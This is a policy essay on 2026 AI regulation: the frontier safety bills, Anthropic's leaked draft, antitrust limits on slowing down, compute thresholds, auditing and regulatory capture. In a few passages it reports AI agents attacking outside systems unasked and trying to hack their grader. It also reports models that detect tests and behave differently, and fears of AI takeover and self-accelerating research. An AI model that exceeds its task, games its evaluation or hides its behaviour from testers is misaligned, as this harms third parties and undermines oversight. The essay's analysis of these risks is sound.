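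OpenAI's own blueprint, published that month, proposed that private assessors examine frontier models, with a role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the requirement would be limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with new releases. It added that, with roughly five frontier companies to examine, government staff might do the job faster and more independently than an industry of assessors that didn't yet exist. OpenAI also wanted developers to remain liable for severe harms, but stated this only as a principle, without a workable standard.

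Amodei's essay, eight days later, went further on the power to block a release. Amodei wanted testers to examine models trained with more than a legally set amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release only on these grounds, with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The more detailed framework that Amodei released with the essay would also require developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to review them.

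He said he had waited until 2026 to ask because the risks had only then become definite. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws had, in his view, proved that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure. He thought policymakers were still at least a year behind. A careful firm could reasonably wait for the risks to become definite, but the timing also suited Anthropic, which had become one of the leading companies by the time it asked for stricter rules.

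Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of their draft, on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits and incident reports, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

### September 2026: a plan to slow down

That summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called this a warning to the whole industry. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He also wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development,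 which could outpace people's ability to control it.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones.

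Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. He did not ask for a halt, but he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong.

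Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that competition was driving companies to take risks, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

A slowdown that applied equally to every company would tend to keep the companies in their current order, which helps the leader. But the leader would also give up the chance to pull further ahead.

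### When does a safety agreement become a cartel?

Sacks has used both "cartel" and "regulatory capture" to describe the companies' plans, but these are different charges. A cartel is a private agreement among competitors to limit what they sell or to fix prices, while regulatory capture works through the state. Firms can want both, because a cartel tends to fall apart when members cheat, and a law can stop them from cheating.

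American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive is not much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to suppress competition. If AI labs privately agreed to delay better models for the sake of safety, a court could reject their defence on the same grounds.

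But competitors may campaign together for a law. In 1961 the US Supreme Court held that a group of railways had not broken antitrust law by lobbying for measures against trucking companies, even though they meant to hurt those companies. So a company that wants an industry-wide slowdown has a strong legal reason to ask Congress for one, whether it is worried about the dangers of AI or about its competitors.

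Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement.

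Public statements alone are weak evidence for such a claim. Rivals often favour the same policy for their own reasons, and courts generally want evidence that the companies did not reach the same view separately. It is harder to say what would happen if the companies did agree. Amodei called outside evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Evaluators who can confirm that nobody is racing ahead would make a sincere safety agreement credible, but they would also help an insincere one last longer, because members of a cartel need to know that the others are keeping their word.

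The government could reduce this danger by setting and publishing the limits itself, so that the companies never negotiate over how fast to go. Most of the antitrust experts asked about AI safety cooperation opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026).

### Calls for the government to set the standards

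In the same week as the lawsuit, Senate negotiators were working on their own bill. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

On 16 September a coalition including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, published the letter. The coalition asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, and to make independent audits compulsory. It also wanted states to keep the right to set stricter rules, so that Congress would not replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

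If the AI companies are Yandle's bootleggers, who support regulation for profit, then the consumer and family groups are his Baptists, who support it on moral grounds, and they asked Congress in the letter not to let the companies write the law. The letter also weakens the claim that demand for AI rules comes mainly from the leading labs. These groups have no market share to protect, though they could still be wrong about which rules would work.

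### The leaked draft

On 16 October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than July's FRONTIER Act.

Like that bill, Anthropic's draft required outside evaluators to assess companies' models, but it set no standards for the evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Gujarat's factories had created a similar market for audits before the experiment there.

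Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court. It would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, giving their expert opinion no special weight. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, noted that the draft did not mention the harm from failing to block it.

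The draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois while leaving child safety laws in place. It would have prevented state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or decided what counted as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules. Hashim considered the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than FRONTIER's.

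Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military uses of its models, and in June Amodei had asked for safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about a lack of enforcement against everyone. Fear of political abuse could explain the court's role, but not why evaluators should certify themselves. In June Amodei had wanted the government to authorise and inspect private evaluators.

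After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

The draft is evidence against the view that Anthropic wants to exclude rivals. A firm seeking a barrier to entry would want audits that were expensive and hard to pass, and these would have been cheap and easy. The draft looks much more like an attempt to limit regulation, which would be corrosive capture if it succeeded. Critics publicly rejected the proposal within days, so it did not result in capture.

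On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive asked for stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected instead that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

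Altman and Brockman of OpenAI also published a call for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Yet Brockman had been an early backer of Leading the Future, which supports candidates who want light rules.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December members of Congress had put forward three main proposals. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, introduced the MONITOR Act. Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then released a draft (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None has become law.

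*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic's leaked draft shows how far the debate had moved in seven weeks.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft (October) | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case | Overridden for frontier AI |
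| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government | Survive |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The government, whose approval every advanced model needs | Survive |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Survive |

Of the three bills, MONITOR is the closest to drug regulation, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay good models. Under the other two, the government has to step in to stop a release, so such a regulator would be more likely to let bad models through.

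FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on the verifiers. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes such verifiers, praised the July version in a statement published by Capitol Releases, saying that a competitive market of verifiers could adapt faster than fixed rules. He added that they must be accountable for real-world outcomes. Bullock's warning about cheap audits applies to a market without that accountability.

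The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, which matters if the danger comes from AI that does research inside the lab. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for harm to others from actions their models took without instructions. But most of these measures would take 18 months to start, and Amodei estimated in September that the dangers he described were 6 to 12 months away. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, which would partly fill the gap, though officials would be using them before the new testing system existed.

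The Obernolte–Trahan draft in June, the July version of FRONTIER, the Senate draft in September and Anthropic's draft in October would all have overridden some state laws, but none of the December bills would override stronger state laws. The companies may now face federal rules on top of state ones, the outcome that the campaign for preemption was meant to prevent.

### What the White House is doing

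Hashim and his colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases, which is nominally voluntary. In July the administration was close to finishing a framework under which companies would submit advanced models for review before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported doubts about how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether companies could really refuse. A company that depends on the government for contracts and permits may not feel free to say no. An informal system also gives companies no published standard to meet and no clear decision to challenge in court, so officials could favour some firms over others more easily than under a licensing law.

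On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and leaves room for future laws. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

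Sacks has therefore welcomed a safety agreement among the largest AI companies while calling a law on the same subject regulatory capture. These positions are consistent if he objects to compulsion, because a voluntary agreement doesn't stop a start-up from releasing a model. They are less consistent if he objects to cartels, since the agreement brought the leading competitors together to set common practices without the public debate a law would have gone through.

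The administration has since added deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the task force met the six companies, which are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). So for now, each company will hire its own auditor, as PIP did.

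## Would the proposed AI rules protect the public or entrench the leading firms?

The AI laws already in place demand less than the bills before Congress. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mostly turn the leading companies' existing practices into requirements. The EU published its code in July 2025, and companies can either sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act or show this some other way.

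### What the leading labs already did

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that set out which dangerous abilities it would test its models for and what precautions it would take in response. OpenAI did the same that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. SB 53 required the largest developers to have such a document, called a safety framework. New York and Illinois also rely on frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

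| Duty | Source | What leading labs did before |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | SB 53, RAISE, EU code | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one |
| Report on major new models | SB 53, RAISE, EU code | Usually, but sometimes late |
| Tell officials about serious incidents by a deadline | SB 53 (15 days), RAISE (72 hours), EU code (2 to 15 days) | Companies chose what to disclose |
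| Outside testing or audits | EU code (with exceptions), Illinois | Sometimes, on the company's terms |

A law that copies existing practice can still change behaviour, because companies don't always follow that practice. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety report, and xAI released Grok 4 that July without one. Under SB 53, California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's breach of its own framework. That is not much to a leading lab. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1 million would pay for about 13 minutes of computing.

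Each company also decides how strict its framework will be, and a company that promises more has more commitments it could violate. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca et al., 2026) describes a similar problem with voluntary disclosure. A firm that documents its systems' weaknesses gives useful information to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, a risk that a firm can avoid by staying silent. SB 53 reduces this disadvantage by making every large developer disclose something, but it doesn't set a minimum level of precaution.

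AI safety frameworks were only two years old when California required them in SB 53, and nobody had shown that they prevent disasters. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents the law as a response to this lack of evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, which officials can check. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules.

But Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply when OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems in the summer of 2026. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures somebody, which probably explains the gap. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, called the gap a mistake.

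### Which developers the thresholds cover

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and does 1.4 × 10^18 useful calculations in that time, reaching the threshold would cost about $140 million, so the law exempts nearly every start-up.

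The threshold of 10^26 calculations may also exempt some of the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer calculations than that. His figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold.

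SB 53's requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model therefore probably didn't apply to most of that year's Claude models. This matters little as long as Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. It would matter more with a less careful developer that never trained a model above the threshold, because the law would not cover that developer at all.

Compute thresholds become less useful as training becomes more efficient. An earlier study found that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 at 16 to 60 times a year, counting improvements in later training. At threefold a year, a model that needs 10^27 calculations today would need 10^26 in about two years. At 16 times a year, that drop would take ten months.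 The higher estimates depend on how the author drew a trend line through the most efficient models. They also don't show how fast the frontier moves, because followers can often copy what leaders have discovered.

A fixed threshold thus burdens newcomers less over time, but it also protects the public less. California could lower it, but a threshold of 10^24 would cover models that cost about $1.4 million to train, including some made by universities. The EU starts at 10^25, and the European Commission can add models below that if it judges them risky enough. This flexibility keeps the law useful, but it also gives officials discretion that companies will try to influence.

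Another option is to regulate companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research, as the policy writers Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025. Efficiency gains would not erode this threshold, but it would miss a dangerous model built cheaply by a small company. Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have discussed basing limits on a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki suggested that labs commit not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a model could become more dangerous without its loss changing.

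Dickinson objects that laws aimed at a new technology entrench incumbents. The high thresholds partly address this, since a law that exempts small firms does not directly raise their costs. He also expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Thresholds don't prevent this and may make it easier, because the few companies a law covers can organise against it.

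### What compliance costs

A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality management system that the AI Act requires for high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants. Running the system would cost about €71,000 a year. Google would hardly notice these costs, but they could be serious for a company of five people. The estimate doesn't cover frontier models, which are subject to different requirements.

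Suppose that frontier rules require companies to spend $10 million a year on staff, tests and audits. This figure is invented, but it can be compared with Anthropic's spending on computing, which was $433 million in 2023 by You's estimate.

| Developer | Annual spending on computing | $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2026 | About $40 billion | 0.025% |
| Anthropic, 2023 | $433 million | 2.3% |
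| Invented small developer | $20 million | 50% |

The small developer could not afford the rules, so an exemption is essential. Anthropic could have paid in 2023, but the cost would have been about 90 times heavier for it then than today. It would also have avoided SB 53's heaviest duties, because its revenue was well below $500 million. The relative burden is greatest for a developer that has just passed the threshold, as Trebbi and his co-authors found for firms with about 500 employees. A burden of a few per cent would probably not stop such a firm from competing.

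Exempt developers may still lose business, as small vendors did after the GDPR. A bank may prefer an AI supplier that has passed an audit, even if the law doesn't require the audit. Letting small developers volunteer for a cheaper version of the same audit would reduce this problem.

Waiting for approval before release could cost a company far more than the paperwork. A start-up that spends $30 million a month and has only one model would spend $60 million while it waited two months for a decision under the MONITOR Act. A leading lab could keep selling its earlier models during its review. Small drug companies face the same disadvantage as the start-up in Carpenter's model.

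### Models that nobody can recall

Before releasing an open-weight model, a company can write a framework, test the model and publish the results, but it can't perform some duties afterwards. It doesn't see how other people use their copies, so it may learn of an incident only from the news. Users can train away the model's safeguards, and their copies will still exist if a court orders the company to withdraw the model. California's vetoed SB 1047 allowed for this by limiting its shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control.

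Liability for what models do without instructions, as in the SAFE AI Act, would also burden the makers of open models more. A company that sells access can monitor its model and cut off a dangerous customer. Unless Congress limits the liability, the maker of an open model could owe damages for copies it cannot monitor or shut down, and few companies would then publish weights.

Regulators have good reason to demand more evidence before the release of an open model, because nobody can withdraw it if it proves harmful. The more damage a model could do, the smaller the chance of harm a regulator should accept. Suppose keeping out a good model would cost the public $100 million. If the company can withdraw a harmful model after $300 million of damage, the regulator should approve it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If nobody can withdraw it and the damage reaches $1.9 billion, the cut-off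 falls to 5%.

Blocking open models would also harm the public. They let researchers examine AI without a company's permission, and they limit what the leading labs can charge. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Models have become much more capable since, so that conclusion may no longer hold for the strongest ones.

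The United States can't recall open models that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have already published. If Congress imposed duties that no open-weight developer could meet, it would remove American competitors to the leading labs, but people could still download the foreign models. Requiring tests before release, with a higher standard for models that can't be withdrawn afterward, would limit the danger without banning open models.

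### Who audits the labs

Illinois goes further than SB 53 by requiring annual third-party audits of frontier developers' safety practices, under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). But the developers hire the auditors, and that arrangement worked badly in Gujarat until the experimenters changed it.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that California will soon designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. The state has until January 2029 to get its full registry of auditors running, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Official accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient one on the list.

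Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an AI body modelled on FINRA, the industry organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive praised the proposal, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces federal law under the supervision of a government agency. Without such a law, a similar AI body would enforce standards that its own members wrote. Members' fees fund FINRA, and an AI body funded the same way could at least stop each lab from paying its own inspector.

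METR, a non-profit in California, is the best-known independent evaluator of frontier AI. It has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and in such a small field evaluators will often know the people they evaluate. The greater problem is that METR depends on the companies for access to their evidence.

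METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and state whether its findings depended on that evidence. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers move faster.

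That is a reasonable motive, since publishing a lab's research methods could make the race more dangerous. But readers can't check the findings, and much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised a similar difficulty. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, but the Anthropic report it was assessing relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see.

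The FDA requires companies to submit full evidence to the government but keeps some of it from the public to protect trade secrets. A law could do the same for AI and fund a second evaluator to repeat part of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the outside evaluators the company is embedding are to come from several organisations. These organisations could check one another, but as long as the access is voluntary, Anthropic could end it.

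### Can a test decide whether a model passes?

Even an honest auditor needs a reliable test. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argued that copying drug approval unchanged would fit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define because developers keep changing it and other companies build on it. Nobody knows the range of possible harms, and a failure in one place may spread to others. They thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI rules could overcome some of these difficulties.

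Testing has improved since, but the models have also become more capable. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that the most capable systems can increasingly detect a test and behave differently during it, which a drug can't do. They also note that most tests examine a model alone, although its effects depend on who uses it and with what safeguards. They favour independent certification based on results in real use. Such evidence would come too late to prevent a catastrophe in the first week of use, but this kind of certification could work well for ordinary harms.

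Results also depend on how much computing a tester allows. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit changes the measured ability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can complete. A model could therefore pass a safety test of its hacking skills at a low limit and fail at a higher one. A regulator would have to set the limit at what a determined criminal or government might use, and raise it as computing became cheaper.

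Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If people use it 100 million times a day, it could still fail nearly 100,000 times a day. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

Current tests are much better at showing danger than safety. If a tester gets a model to break into a well-protected bank, the model has that ability, while a failed attempt may show only that the tester lacked time or skill. Test results can therefore justify stopping a release but not approving one, which suits the FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals better than the MONITOR Act. A regulator under MONITOR might have to approve models on weak evidence or delay nearly all of them. The regulator could reduce this problem by first approving release to a small group of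 users, though this would not help with open-weight models.

### What the studies of influence found

For a 2024 paper, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about the industry's influence on it. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described advocacy and 10 described influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The interviews recorded what these experts suspected and did not measure how often companies succeeded.

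In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage for examples of capture. They defined 27 ways in which companies might capture regulation, including lobbying, hiring former officials, exaggerating what AI can do and ignoring existing laws. They labelled 100 articles and found 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

The number is less informative than it seems. The researchers chose 25 of the articles because they concerned regulation and capture, and took the other 75 from Reuters' coverage of periods around international AI summits and EU negotiations. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they chose but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Two people labelled each article separately, and their labels matched exactly in 21 cases and not at all in 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any labels they could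 not agree on.

Many of the labels also describe conduct that does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. A company that complains about unfair rules, or breaks a privacy law, has not necessarily changed any policy. Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or show what caused any rule. Their call to treat the problem as an emergency goes beyond this evidence. The most common argument they found in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, which fits an industry trying to weaken rules better than one trying to use them to keep out competitors.

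Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical information. They used software to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests concerning AI. Among comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control the information officials receive. But citation counts don't show which comments officials believed, and the researchers could not observe private meetings.

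In a 2025 paper that Tran and colleagues discuss, Yew and Judge argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit the companies. Their argument is plausible because SB 53 relies on frameworks that the companies write themselves.

The history of SB 53 is stronger evidence of capture than anything in these studies. An earlier version required independent audits, so critics can point to a specific stronger policy. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators then weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies. It is harder to prove that the lobbying caused the change, because legislators needed Newsom's signature and he had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. If it did, this was weak corrosive capture, since Californians still got a new disclosure law.
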